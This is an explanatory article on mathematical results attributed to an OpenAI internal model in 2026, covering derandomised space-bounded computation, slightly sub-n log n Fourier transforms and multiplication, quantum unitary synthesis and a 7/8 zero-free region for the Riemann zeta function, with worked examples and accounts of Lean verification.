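| 2021 | Hoza | (log n)^(3/2) / √(log log n) | 43 |
| 2026 | Internal model | log n | 20 |

Researchers had expected that L = BPL. Adam Klivans and Dieter van Melkebeek derived it in 2002 from a plausible but unproved assumption about the size of circuits. The result is therefore less of a surprise than the Unique Games theorem, but a whole community of specialists had been unable to prove it. Reingold joked that he had kept quiet when AI solved problems outside his field, and had seen how serious the situation was only "when they came for RL vs. L" (message published in Aaronson, 2026, *Podcast about the Topic*).

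### How the proof removes the coins

The proof also works with matrices, but it does not compute powers of A. Let S be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another, where each state includes the time on a clock, so that the algorithm never returns to an earlier state. Let e be the list of probabilities of answering "yes" in the next step, and p the list of probabilities of ever answering "yes". Then

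p = e + Sp, or equivalently (I − S)p = e,

where I is the identity matrix. Suppose that state A leads to B or C with a probability of 1/2 each, that B always answers "yes" and that C does so half the time. The probability for A is then 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

This is easy if the whole list p fits in memory, but p has polynomially many entries and the available memory holds only a few. The algorithm has to recompute the others whenever it needs them, and each level of nested computation takes up more memory.

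One can change the equation without changing its solution by multiplying both sides by I + E for some matrix E. The new matrix S′ then satisfies

I − S′ = (I + E)(I − S),

and the new right-hand side is (I + E)e. With E = S, for example, S′ is S², which describes two steps at once. Repeating this is the classical method of repeated squaring. It needs about log n rounds, and with the ordinary way of nesting them, each round needs about log n bits of its own. That gives (log n)² again.

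The internal model chose E more selectively. According to Xie, each stage moves part of the probability from S into the right-hand side, where it needs no further steps. The stage also holds back the correction at states that would otherwise receive too much probability, and splits large entries among several copies of a state. Each stage shrinks the largest entry by a large fixed factor and at most doubles the number of active states. After O(log n) stages, all entries are small, and the number of states is still polynomial in n because doubling it O(log n) times multiplies it by at most a power of n.

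The stages still need random choices, for example to estimate an average over many states, but they all use the same seed of O(log n) random bits, which describes a few small matrices and some extra numbers. A deterministic algorithm can therefore store the complete seed and try every possible value, whereas Nisan, Saks and Zhou had to store a list of hash functions.

The remaining problem is the memory for the nested computations. The proof limits this partly with an idea from catalytic computing, in which an algorithm uses memory that already holds other data and restores that data afterwards. For example, adding 0110 to the stored string 1011 bit by bit, modulo 2, gives 1101, and adding 0110 again gives back 1011. This lets the nested computations compare long identifiers in one shared piece of memory and keep only a few bits of their own. Together with a careful order of evaluation, this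 limits the total memory to O(log n).

The computer-checked proof in Lean establishes that L = RL and RL = BPL for Turing machines with several tapes that flip fresh coins at each step. Xie found that the Lean files leave out the manuscript's explicit method for converting a randomized algorithm into one without coins, along with the numerical bounds. Anyone who wants to use that method therefore has to rely on the manuscript's text.

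The method would not be practical. The proof uses eight constants, chosen in turn so that each is sufficiently large compared with the previous ones, and the constant factor in front of log n could therefore be enormous. The theorem also leaves open the more famous question of whether coin flips can save time rather than memory, that is, whether P = BPP.

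## Fourier transforms, multiplication and quantum circuits: results dated 23 September to 5 October

The internal model's manuscript on integer multiplication is dated 23 September, as are its proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture and L = RL = BPL. It gives a method for multiplying n-digit numbers in slightly fewer than n log n steps, which many computer scientists had believed impossible since 1971. A manuscript dated 25 September does the same for the discrete Fourier transform, which is used throughout digital audio, imaging and radio. A third, dated 5 October, answers a question about quantum computers that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007.

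### The fast Fourier transform

The discrete Fourier transform takes a list of n numbers, such as successive measurements of a sound wave, and calculates how strongly each of n frequencies contributes to it. For the numbers x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, the result for frequency k is

yₖ = x₀ + x₁ω^k + x₂ω^(2k) + … + xₙ₋₁ω^((n−1)k),

where ω is a complex number whose powers go once around a circle of radius 1 in n equal steps. For n = 4, ω is i, with the powers 1, i, −1 and −i. The list 1, 2, 3, 4 then gives

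- y₀ = 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10
- y₁ = 1 + 2i − 3 − 4i = −2 − 2i
- y₂ = 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 = −2
- y₃ = 1 − 2i − 3 + 4i = −2 + 2i

Each of the n results is a sum of n terms, so this direct method takes about n² steps, or a trillion steps for a million numbers.

The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, avoids repeating work. It first adds and subtracts the numbers in the first and third positions, 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 − 3 = −2, and does the same with those in the second and fourth, 2 + 4 = 6 and 2 − 4 = −2. It then uses each of these sums and differences twice to get the results, which are 4 + 6, 4 − 6, −2 + i × (−2) and −2 − i × (−2).

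The same method works for longer lists. The algorithm separates the numbers in odd positions from those in even positions, transforms each half, and combines the halves in about n steps. A list of n numbers can be halved log₂ n times, so the total is about n log₂ n steps. For a million numbers, that is about 20 million steps instead of a trillion.

### Multiplying whole numbers

The school method for multiplying two n-digit numbers multiplies every digit of one by every digit of the other, which takes n² digit products. *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers* (Murtagh, 2026) recounts that people believed for millennia that nothing faster existed, until Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, found a better method in 1960. He replaced four products with three. For 12 × 56 these are 1 × 5 = 5, 2 × 6 = 12 and (1 + 2) × (5 + 6) = 33. Subtracting the first two from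 the third leaves 16, the number of tens, so the answer is 500 + 160 + 12 = 672. Repeating this on shorter and shorter pieces of long numbers takes about n^1.585 steps.

Multiplying with Fourier transforms is faster still. Vitalik (2026), co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, uses the example 1,234 × 5,678 in *What AI math is like*. Adding the digit products for each place gives 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32, and carrying turns these into 7,006,652. The hundreds place, for instance, gets 2 × 8 + 3 × 7 + 4 × 6 = 61. To get all these sums at once, the method pads both lists of digits with zeros to length eight, transforms them, multiplies the results entry by entry and reverses the transform. That takes eight multiplications instead of sixteen, plus the work of the transforms. The example uses remainders after division by 337 instead of complex numbers, which avoids rounding errors. Each sum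 contains at most four products of digits, so it cannot exceed 4 × 81 = 324, and the remainders lose no information.

In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen turned this idea into an algorithm that takes n log n log log n steps, and conjectured that the fewest steps possible was n log n. Harvey and van der Hoeven reached that number in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)* (2021), with an algorithm they announced in 2019. They reduced multiplication to Fourier transforms in several dimensions, and used bell-shaped curves to resample the data so that the length of every dimension became a power of two, for which especially fast methods exist.

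| Year | Method | Steps for n-bit numbers | Value for n = 1,000,000, without constant factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | School method | n² | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| 1960 | Karatsuba | n^1.585 | 3,200,000,000 |
| 1971 | Schönhage and Strassen | n log n log log n | 86,000,000 |
| 2019 | Harvey and van der Hoeven | n log n | 20,000,000 |
| 2026 | Internal model | n (log n)^(1 − 2⁻¹⁸²) | 20,000,000 |

### The new bounds and what they count

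Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks records for fast algorithms, lists both of the internal model's bounds as O(n (log n)^(1 − ε)), meaning at most some fixed multiple of n (log n)^(1 − ε). The value of ε is 10⁻¹³ for the Fourier transform and 2⁻¹⁸², or about 1.63 × 10⁻⁵⁵, for multiplication. Aaronson described the exponent of the logarithm in both results as 0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9's". His figure is exact for the Fourier transform, but the exponent for multiplication begins with 54 nines after the decimal point.

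The two results are based on different counts. Theorists usually measure the work in a Fourier transform by the number of gates in a linear circuit, a model that Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*. Each gate takes two numbers that are already available, multiplies each by any constant and adds the products. The size of the constants doesn't affect the count. The fast transform of 1, 2, 3, 4 takes eight gates.

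An analysis of multiplication has to count operations on individual digits, because the question is how many steps large numbers require. Harvey and van der Hoeven counted steps on a multitape Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on each of several tapes. Schönhage had shown in 1980 that a fixed multiple of n steps is enough on a machine that can follow a pointer to any place in its memory in one step. A bound just below n log n would be weaker than Schönhage's on that type of machine, so the result is an advance only for stricter models of computation, such as the Turing machine.

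Earlier proofs that n log n is necessary all had extra conditions, so the Fourier result does not contradict them. In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern proved the bound for linear circuits in which no constant is larger than 1 in absolute value. Each gate in such a circuit can at most double the largest volume that the circuit's numbers describe, while the Fourier transform multiplies volume by n^(n/2). The circuit therefore needs at least log₂(n^(n/2)) = (n/2) log₂ n gates. A circuit with fewer gates must use larger constants, which can magnify rounding errors.

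### How the multiplication algorithm saves steps

Vitalik explains that the new multiplication algorithm still transforms the digits, multiplies the results entry by entry and reverses the transform, but computes the transforms differently.

The first step is to choose a length that is a product of different primes, such as 15 = 3 × 5. The fifteen numbers then go into a grid with 3 rows and 5 columns. The remainder when a number's position is divided by 3 gives its row, and the remainder when it is divided by 5 gives its column. Transforming every row and then every column gives the 15-number transform. With k primes, the grid has k dimensions.

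The next step breaks up the transforms of prime length. Older algorithms by Charles Rader and Leo Bluestein reduce each one to multiplications of single numbers and "butterflies". A butterfly replaces two numbers with two combinations of them, as when 1 and 3 became 4 and −2. An ordinary program would finish one dimension of the grid before starting the next, but the new algorithm performs butterflies in many dimensions at the same time.

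A Walsh transform is made up of butterflies in k dimensions. It acts on 2^k numbers at the corners of a k-dimensional cube and combines neighbouring corners along one direction at a time, which normally takes k rounds. The gain comes from performing a huge number of Walsh transforms together.

An example with two cubes shows where a saving might come from. The algorithm tracks which directions of each cube it has processed, and it may add or subtract two cubes only if it has processed the same directions in both. Additions and subtractions can swap the contents of two cubes, apart from a sign. For example, starting with 5 and 3, adding the second number to the first gives 8 and 3, subtracting the first from the second gives 8 and −5, and adding the second to the first again gives 3 and −5. If the cubes start out differing in one direction, a swap partway through lets each skip a round, so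 they need 2k − 2 rounds in total instead of 2k. But the algorithm must first bring the cubes into the same state and later undo this, which takes two rounds and cancels the saving.

Using two cubes therefore gives no gain. Vitalik writes that the faster method needs a large k and an enormous batch of transforms, and even then is only slightly faster.

### How small the gain is

The new Fourier bound is smaller than n log n by a factor of (log n)^ε. For a million numbers, log n is about 20, so with ε = 10⁻¹³ this factor is about 1.0000000000003. That would save a few millionths of one step out of 20 million. To halve the number of steps, log n would have to be 2 to the power of ten trillion, a number with about three trillion decimal digits. The exponent for multiplication is even closer to 1. All these figures ignore constant factors, which could make the new algorithms far slower than the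 old ones.

The result is of theoretical interest because any positive ε disproves the claim that n log n is the limit. Cook (2026), a mathematical consultant, wrote in *Faster Fourier Transform* that it seemed impossible to do better, as it provably is for sorting a list by comparisons. Cook judged that the result has no practical value for now, but wondered whether "the ε crack will grow".

By 11 October, according to Big O Speedrun, contributors had raised ε for the Fourier transform to 0.00102, ten billion times the original value, with a proof in Lean. This stronger bound also confirms that the internal model was right about n log n, whether or not the model's own manuscript is correct. For a million numbers, an ε of 0.00102 saves only 0.3 per cent, ignoring constant factors. For multiplication, the site listed ε values of 0.00152 and 0.0016, of which people had checked only the first.

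On 24 November OpenAI released a much stronger theorem with a Lean proof. It shows that linear circuits for the Fourier transform need at least on the order of n√(log n) gates, and that n (log n)^(1/2 + δ) gates are enough for any δ > 0. The exponent of the logarithm can therefore be lowered from 1 to about 1/2, but no further. According to Maier, the faster circuits also process many Walsh transforms together, with shifted signs. A polynomial then gives almost all of the results correctly, and its degree grows only like the square root of the number of dimensions. The circuits correct the few wrong values separately, since their positions are known in advance.

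For a million samples, the largest possible saving is a factor of √20, or about 4.5. Maier expects medical scanners and audio software to keep using the 1965 method, because the circuit model ignores memory access and data movement, which take up most of the time in real programs.

### Aaronson's answer to the practical objection

Readers of Aaronson's blog repeatedly asked what practical use the results had. On 9 October he replied that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of them, and certainly did not expect anyone to deploy the new Fourier algorithm soon. But he thought that anyone who harped on this "simply doesn't understand what mathematical progress looks like". He had no doubt that if mathematicians came to understand the new ideas in all 372 results, they could do many new things with them, some of practical value. He saw this as another reason to keep human understanding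 at the centre of mathematics, unless people were happy to leave both the understanding and the applications to AI.

The Fourier transform supports the first half of his argument. A saving too small to measure led to a ten-billionfold improvement in five days, which probably wouldn't have happened if everyone had dismissed the first result as useless. The second half, that applications will follow, is a prediction from the history of mathematics, and nothing in the seven weeks to 24 November confirmed it for these algorithms. Vitalik calls most of the recent AI-discovered algorithms "galactic", meaning they would be useful only for inputs far larger than anyone will ever have.

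### The unitary synthesis problem

The state of a quantum computer with n qubits, or quantum bits, is a list of 2ⁿ complex numbers called amplitudes, one for each string of n ordinary bits. The squared size of an amplitude is the probability that a measurement gives its string. An n-qubit operation, called a unitary, multiplies the list by a 2ⁿ-by-2ⁿ matrix that keeps the total probability at 1. For example, the four-number Fourier transform becomes a 2-qubit unitary when its results are divided by 2.

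A quantum computer builds large operations from gates that act on one or two qubits. The Fourier transform of about a million amplitudes takes only about 200 gates on 20 qubits, though nobody can read out all the resulting amplitudes. Most operations on n qubits need on the order of 4ⁿ gates, because their matrices have 4ⁿ entries and there are far too few smaller circuits to produce them all.

Aaronson and Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer can carry out every n-qubit operation U in polynomial time if it is given a classical oracle chosen for U. An oracle is an imaginary device that computes some function A from bit strings to 0 or 1 in a single step, however hard A is to compute. *unitaryQIP = unitaryPSPACE* (2026) adds the exact conditions. For each n, a single polynomial-size circuit, which an ordinary algorithm can write down, must approximate every n-qubit operation to within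 a fixed error, and only the function A may depend on U.

A function on strings of 3n bits can store the information. It has 8ⁿ values, enough for several bits about each of the 4ⁿ matrix entries once n is more than a few qubits, and longer strings give more precision. The hard part is using the information quickly.

The problem is much easier for a single quantum state, as Aaronson noted in *Open Problems Related to Quantum Query Complexity* (2021). The computer can set the qubits one at a time, each time looking up the probability that the next one is 1, and then look up the phases of the amplitudes. With a suitable oracle, it can also imitate U on any polynomial number of chosen starting strings. But it has to implement U on all 2ⁿ strings and their superpositions. If the computer looks up the output for a string x and writes it next to x, the leftover copy of x prevents different inputs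 from interfering as they should. To erase x, the computer has to work it out from the output, which is like running U backwards and is as hard as the original problem.

### Partial results before October 2026

In the obvious solution, the oracle stores a complete circuit for U, and the computer reads and runs it. This takes about 4ⁿ steps. Gregory Rosenthal reduced this to about 2^(n/2) in *Query and Depth Upper Bounds for Quantum Unitaries via Grover Search* (2021), using the quantum algorithm for searching unsorted lists. For 100 qubits, this lowers the step count from about 10⁶⁰ to about 10¹⁵, but the count still grows exponentially with n.

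Rosenthal also describes a polynomial-time method by Irani and colleagues that relies on postselection, the hypothetical ability to keep only runs in which a measurement gives a desired result. The computer prepares a state that encodes U, which is possible because single states are easy to prepare, and then teleports the input through it. The output is correct only if the teleportation measurement gives one particular result out of 4ⁿ. Without postselection, the method would succeed on 20 qubits about once in a trillion attempts.

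Alex Lombardi, Fermi Ma and John Wright proved the main negative result, that a circuit that queries the oracle only once needs exponentially many qubits to solve the problem. Nobody could extend this to two queries. In September 2026, *From Bits to Qubits*, a survey of ways to load data into quantum computers, still gave the number of queries needed as between 2 and the order of 2^(n/2).

### The positive answer and the missing oracle

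The internal model proved that polynomial time is always enough. Aaronson wrote that most researchers had expected the opposite. Their expectation was understandable, since the best known algorithm still took exponential time after 19 years and the only proved limit suggested that polynomial time would not always be enough.

There had also been hints that the answer was yes. *Random-Oracle Unitary Synthesis is Impossible* (2026), which in October still called progress on the problem "rather modest", mentions evidence that fast quantum algorithms can use a function to carry out a large class of operations that resemble random ones. Brakerski and Yuen had shown earlier in 2026 that a good enough imitation of random operations would settle the problem positively. The paper's own impossibility theorem concerns functions chosen at random, so it does not conflict with the internal model's result,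 in which the function is chosen to suit U.

The theorem implies that if an operation is hard for quantum computers, every function that would make it easy must be hard too, since otherwise the computer could calculate the function itself without the oracle. As far as anyone knew before the proof, some quantum operations might have stayed hard even if every yes-or-no problem were easy, and researchers would then have needed a separate, purely quantum theory of difficulty. *Unitary complexity in polynomial space* (2026), another October paper, still considered both possibilities.

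However, the theorem only shows that a suitable function exists. It doesn't give an efficient way to compute the function, and for most operations no efficient way exists. If short circuits could compute the right function for every U, then short circuits could also carry out every U, but there are too few short circuits to do that.

That argument does not rule out particular operations with a short description, which researchers care about most. One would decode Hawking radiation, the faint radiation that a black hole should emit, to recover information about what fell in. Others would break schemes for quantum money, which rely on quantum states that are hard to copy. Aaronson had hoped in 2021 that a positive answer would show that such operations are easy if classical complexity classes collapsed, for example if polynomial time turned out to be as powerful as polynomial memory (P = PSPACE).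 Showing this would still require a way to compute the oracle's answers from the operation's description using only polynomial memory.

*From Bits to Qubits* points out that, even without such a method, any oracle for n-bit questions can be replaced by a circuit with only about n layers of gates, if the circuit may use exponentially many extra qubits. Every n-qubit operation therefore has a circuit with polynomially many layers but exponential width.

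## The quasi-Riemann hypothesis: a proof dated 30 September

OpenAI's main manuscript on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis is dated 30 September 2026. It concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers occur. The Riemann hypothesis of 1859 states that all the zeros in a certain strip of the complex plane lie on its middle line. The internal model proved that these zeros at least stay a fixed distance from the strip's edges, which nobody had proved before for any distance, however small.

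### The zeta function and the critical strip

For s greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

For example, ζ(2) = 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6, or about 1.645. Leonhard Euler connected the zeta function with the primes by discovering that multiplying the factors 1/(1 − 1/p^s) for all primes p gives the same value as the sum. With s = 2, the factors for 2, 3, 5 and 7 multiply to 4/3 × 9/8 × 25/24 × 49/48, which is already about 1.595.

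Bernhard Riemann let s be a complex number σ + it, with real part σ and imaginary part t. The sum converges only if σ is greater than 1, but the function extends smoothly in exactly one way to all other complex numbers except s = 1, where it becomes infinite. A zero is a value of s for which ζ(s) = 0. The zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on are easy to find. All the others lie in the critical strip, where σ is between 0 and 1, and the lowest is at about 1/2 + 14.13i. Riemann approximated at least three of these zeros, according to *A Method for Verifying the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Hiary, Ireland and Kyi, 2024).

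The zeros are symmetrical about the line σ = 1/2, so a zero with real part 0.9 would have a partner at the same height with real part 0.1. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, no such pairs exist. Computers have checked the first 12 trillion zeros, and all of them lie on the line, according to *Модель OpenAI нашла лазейку в гипотезе Римана* by the Russian outlet SecurityLab (2026). In August, Claude proved that at least 67.2 per cent of all zeros lie there, according to Anthropic; the previous bound was 41.6 per cent. But neither result excludes a zero with real part 0.999 at some enormous height.

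### How the zeros control the count of primes

The prime number theorem says that the number of primes up to x, written π(x), is close to Li(x), the integral of 1/log t up to x, where log is the natural logarithm. The zeros determine how close. The exact formula is simplest for a related count, ψ(x), in which every power of a prime p up to x counts as log p. For x = 10, these powers are 2, 4, 8, 3, 9, 5 and 7, so ψ(10) = 3 log 2 + 2 log 3 + log 5 + log 7, or about 7.83. The formula is

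ψ(x) = x − (the sum of x^ρ/ρ over all zeros ρ in the critical strip) − some small terms.

A zero at ρ = β + iγ adds a wave to the count. The imaginary part γ determines how fast the wave oscillates as x grows, and the real part β determines its size, which is x^β/|ρ|. At x = 10^24, the lowest zero contributes a wave of size 7 × 10^10. If its real part were 0.99 instead of 1/2, the wave's size would be 4 × 10^22, more than 500 billion times larger. Knowing where most of the zeros are isn't enough, because a single zero near the edge could ruin the estimate for large x.

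If no zero has a real part above θ, then π(x) and Li(x) differ by at most a constant times x^θ log x (Cook, 2026, *Consequences of progress toward the Riemann Hypothesis*). The full hypothesis gives θ = 1/2.

### The theorem

The internal model proved that ζ(s) has no zeros with real part above 7/8. By symmetry, it has none in the critical strip with real part below 1/8 either, so a quarter of the strip is now known to be free of zeros.

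The theorem also covers every Dirichlet L-function. These are relatives of the zeta function in which each term has a coefficient that depends on the remainder of n after division by some number q. For q = 4, one of them is

L(s) = 1 − 1/3^s + 1/5^s − 1/7^s + …,

with a plus sign for remainder 1, a minus sign for remainder 3, and no even terms. Its zeros control how evenly the primes divide between these two remainders. With q = 10, the L-functions do the same for primes ending in 1, 3, 7 and 9.

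Earlier zero-free regions narrowed with height. Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved in 1896 that no zero lies on the edge σ = 1. Three years later, de la Vallée Poussin proved that no zero at height t has σ above 1 − c/log t, where c is a positive constant. With c = 0.18, this region is 0.0065 wide at height 10^12 and 0.0008 wide at height 10^100. Later mathematicians found regions that narrow more slowly, but their widths still fall towards zero. The new region is 0.125 wide at every height.

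This improves the bound on the error in counting primes up to x. Previously, mathematicians could prove that the error was smaller than x by a factor that grows without limit, but more slowly than any fixed positive power of x, even x^0.001. Now this factor is x^(1/8), apart from a logarithm.

At x = 10^24, x^(7/8) is 10^21 and x^(1/2) is 10^12. Ignoring smaller factors, the theorem limits the error to the order of 10^21, which is about 5 per cent of the roughly 1.8 × 10^22 primes up to x. The full hypothesis would limit it to the order of 10^12, or about one part in 18 billion. The true error is about 1.7 × 10^10.

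However, the smaller factors matter at this size. Log x is about 55, so the full bound is 55 × 10^21, which is more than the number of primes. The theorem therefore gives no useful information about primes up to 10^24. If we ignore constants, it becomes informative at about 10^30, and at 10^100 it limits the error to roughly one part in 60 million.

### Siegel zeros

For Dirichlet L-functions, mathematicians could not rule out one exceptional zero in the narrowing region. This hypothetical zero, called a Siegel zero or Landau–Siegel zero, would have to be a real number very close to 1 and could occur only if the coefficients are all 1, −1 or 0.

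Nobody has ever found such a zero. Lu, Zaman and Zhao (2026), in *Numerical Computations concerning Landau–Siegel Zeros*, checked every L-function of this type for q up to 10^10 and found no real zero at or above 1 − 1/(5 log q), which is about 0.991 for the largest q. A computer can't check every q, but the new theorem excludes real zeros between 7/8 and 1 for all q, as *Upper Bounds on the de Bruijn-Newman constant for Dirichlet L-functions* (2026) points out.

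A Siegel zero would distort the distribution of the primes over a very long range. Normally, the primes up to x are split about equally among the possible remainders after division by q. A Siegel zero β would change the number of primes for each remainder by a term proportional to x^β, raising it for half of the remainders and lowering it for the other half. If β were 0.999999, for example, x^β would still be 99.95 per cent of x at x = 10^200, so almost all the primes up to that point would leave one of only half the possible remainders.

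Siegel zeros also matter for number systems such as the numbers a + b√−5, in which 6 factors both as 2 × 3 and as (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). The class number h measures how far a system is from unique factorisation, which holds when h = 1. For the system built from √−d, where −d is the discriminant and d is greater than 4,

h = √d × L(1)/π,

where L is the matching L-function. For d = 163, √d is about 12.77 and L(1) about 0.246, so h = 1. This is the reason why n² + n + 41, whose discriminant is −163, gives forty primes in a row.

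If L had a zero very close to 1, L(1) would be tiny, and the class number h could be small even for a very large d. Carl Ludwig Siegel proved in 1935 that h must still grow almost as fast as √d, but his proof contains a constant that nobody could compute, so it couldn't be used to list all the systems with a given class number. The best general bound with computable constants, from the 1980s, grows no faster than log d. With Siegel zeros excluded, h is at least a computable constant times √d/log d. For d = 10^24, ignoring constants, the guaranteed minimum rises from about 55 to about 18 billion.

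### From zeros to plus and minus signs

The proof turns the question about zeros into one about cancellation. Where ζ(s) is zero, 1/ζ(s) is infinite, and Euler's product gives

1/ζ(s) = 1 − 1/2^s − 1/3^s − 1/5^s + 1/6^s − 1/7^s + 1/10^s − …

The coefficient of 1/n^s is the Möbius function μ(n). It is 0 if a square larger than 1 divides n. Otherwise it is 1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if n has an odd number. From n = 1 to 10, the values are 1, −1, −1, 0, −1, 1, −1, 0, 0 and 1, which add up to −1. If the sum up to x always stayed below about x^(7/8), 1/ζ(s) would be finite for every s with a real part above 7/8, so ζ would have no zeros there. Random signs would give a sum of about √x, which corresponds to the full Riemann hypothesis.

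It's hard to prove such cancellation directly because μ(n) depends on the complete factorisation of n. The internal model worked with a larger number system, the Eisenstein integers a + bω, where ω is a cube root of 1 other than 1. This system contains all six sixth roots of 1, so it has characters with two, three or six possible values. A character is a rule that assigns a root of 1 to each number so that the value of a product is the product of the values.

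A Gauss sum multiplies the values of a character by equally spaced points on the unit circle and adds the products. For ordinary whole numbers and the prime 5, the two-valued character is 1 at 1 and 4, which are squares modulo 5, and −1 at 2 and 3. The Gauss sum is then 2 cos 72° − 2 cos 144°, which equals √5. Cubic and sextic Gauss sums use characters with three and six values.

Xie describes how the proof removes the Möbius signs. It starts with a weighted average that contains them and applies Poisson summation, an identity that replaces a sum over evenly spaced points with a sum over frequencies. This produces sextic Gauss sums, and a known identity then absorbs the Möbius signs and turns these sums into cubic ones.

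The cubic Gauss sums are the coefficients of a cubic theta function, which Tomio Kubota and Samuel Patterson had studied decades earlier. Theta functions obey transformation laws that relate a difficult sum to another one. In the simplest case, adding e^(−πn²/100) over all integers n gives exactly 10 times the sum of e^(−100πn²). The first sum has about two dozen sizeable terms. In the second, every term except n = 0 is negligible, so the total equals 10 to more than 130 decimal places. The cubic theta function's law is more complicated, but it is equally useful in the proof because it replaces six-valued characters with two-valued ones.

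This matters because of the large sieve, an inequality that limits the average size of many character sums at once. For M two-valued characters and sums of L terms, the bound is proportional to M + L. The general bound for three-valued characters has an extra term, (ML)^(2/3). If M and L are both a million, this term is 100 million, while M + L is only 2 million. Mathematicians can't expect to remove the extra term for general coefficients, but the proof avoids it because its coefficients come from a theta function.

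Leech and colleagues write that the manuscript proves a new sieve and describes its contribution as making two existing comparison methods compatible. The new sieve is presumably the sharper inequality for these special coefficients.

### Two ways of computing one average

The two methods are easiest to recognise in the summary by Liu (2026), in *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis*. The proof computes the same average in two ways:

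- The transformation law of the theta function, together with estimates of mean squares, shows directly that the average is small.
- Poisson summation splits the average into a main term, which contains the reciprocal 1/L(s) of one L-function, and many other terms, which contain the reciprocals of related L-functions.

If the other terms are small too, the main term must be small, and 1/L(s) stays finite further to the left than before. Here L(s) is a Hecke L-function, the counterpart over the Eisenstein integers of a Dirichlet L-function. The proof has to treat all Hecke L-functions of finite order together, because the argument for each one involves others.

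Let β* be the smallest number such that no zero of any of these functions has a real part above it, and suppose that β* is greater than 7/8. The comparison then shows that 1/L(s) is finite within some fixed distance to the left of β* for every function in the family, so none of them has a zero whose real part is within that distance of β*. But by the definition of β*, some of them must have zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to β*. This contradiction shows that β* is at most 7/8.

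The hardest part is controlling the other terms, because their L-functions could also have zeros far to the right. The proof shows that such a zero forces two particular sums to be unusually large at the same time. Bounds on average fourth powers then limit how often this can happen. For example, if the fourth powers of 1,000 numbers average 1, at most 62 of them can be 2 or more, since 2⁴ is 16. L-functions with such zeros are therefore too rare for their terms to outweigh the main term.

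A simple version of the argument gives 11/12. The proof then adds selected prime factors to the average, with a total size governed by a number ℓ, and reaches the boundary

11/12 − ℓ/4.

With ℓ = 1/6, this is 7/8. A larger ℓ would lower the boundary further but create extra errors. The second stage depends on the first, because its counting argument uses the fact that no zero lies beyond 11/12.

The result for the zeta function follows because the simplest Hecke L-function over the Eisenstein integers is ζ(s) multiplied by a Dirichlet L-function. The other factor is finite in the critical strip, so any zero of ζ there is also a zero of the product. The same argument works for the other Dirichlet L-functions.

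### The debt to Dunn and Radziwiłł

Several parts of the proof come from work by Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University. In 1846, Ernst Kummer noticed that the cubic Gauss sums for small primes favour certain values. Dunn and Radziwiłł's 2021 paper explained the pattern, assuming a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis.

To do so, they worked out explicit formulas for the cubic theta function near its cusps, the points where its domain stretches to infinity. Xie lists these formulas among the tools the proof reuses, along with large sieves by other mathematicians. Dunn and Radziwiłł also showed, under the same assumption, that the extra term in the general cubic large sieve is necessary, which may have discouraged others from trying this route.

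"Seeing our tools used in OpenAI's proof was unexpected," Dunn said in Georgia Tech's *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis*. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts, but this proof connected existing ones. Xie's initial search found no earlier work using the cubic theta function to bound sums of Möbius signs. So the proof's components were mostly known, and its main novelty was combining them for this purpose.

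### Production and Lean certificate

Because OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for this result, the proof probably needed far more computing than most results in the October release. It could also have involved many agents, help from staff or hints from earlier proofs, as with Navier–Stokes. OpenAI had set agents to work on the full Riemann hypothesis at the beginning of September, so the theorem may have started as a by-product of that attempt.

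The proof's correctness does not depend on how OpenAI produced it. The 199-page manuscript has a Lean certificate, and the GitHub user davegoldblatt independently replicated the check. Leech and colleagues report that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for error in translating the theorem into Lean. Liu says the certificate covers the 7/8 theorem for the zeta function and for the Dirichlet and Hecke L-functions, but not the applications later in the manuscript.

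Xie had advised readers to check how the proof tracks the characters when it applies the theta function's transformation law, and whether its constants depend on the character. An error in either place would have been easy to miss in 199 pages, but the certificate rules out such an error for the main theorem.

### How number theorists unpacked the proof by 19 October

The certificate did not explain the proof, so number theorists turned to the shorter, 49-page manuscript dated 5 October. It reaches only 11/12, by a somewhat different argument, but is much easier to read. By 19 October, several specialists had independently reconstructed its main argument. One reconstruction filled about half a page and others seven to 13 pages, according to SecurityLab's summary of the Quanta article. Four days later, Dunn told Georgia Tech that he believed the 11/12 manuscript was correct, and that he and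 other mathematicians were still reviewing it and its sources.

*Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using $\mathbb{Q}(i)$* (Ji, 2026), another short proof published later, replaces the Eisenstein integers with the Gaussian integers a + bi, and cubic Gauss sums with quartic ones, whose characters take four values. Its boundary is only 599/600, but any boundary below 1 proves the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The method therefore doesn't depend on special properties of the Eisenstein integers, although using them gives a better bound.

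### Extensions and applications

Other researchers began to improve the theorem within days. In a paper of 10 October, also formalised in Lean, Liu kept OpenAI's strategy but adjusted its parameters. This lowered the boundary from 0.875 to about 0.874957, and Liu proved that the same estimates cannot give a lower value. *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lowered the boundary slightly further by adding a new estimate.

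Cureton and Thorner's extension was more useful. *Averages of Artin characters and their relation to the Davenport–Heilbronn theorem* (2026) reports that they used an AI system, AxiomProver, to generate and verify a proof for the Dedekind zeta function of every number field. A number field is a system such as the Gaussian integers with division allowed, and its Dedekind zeta function describes its primes. *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke L-functions over number fields and Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) has since improved on their boundary of 31/32.

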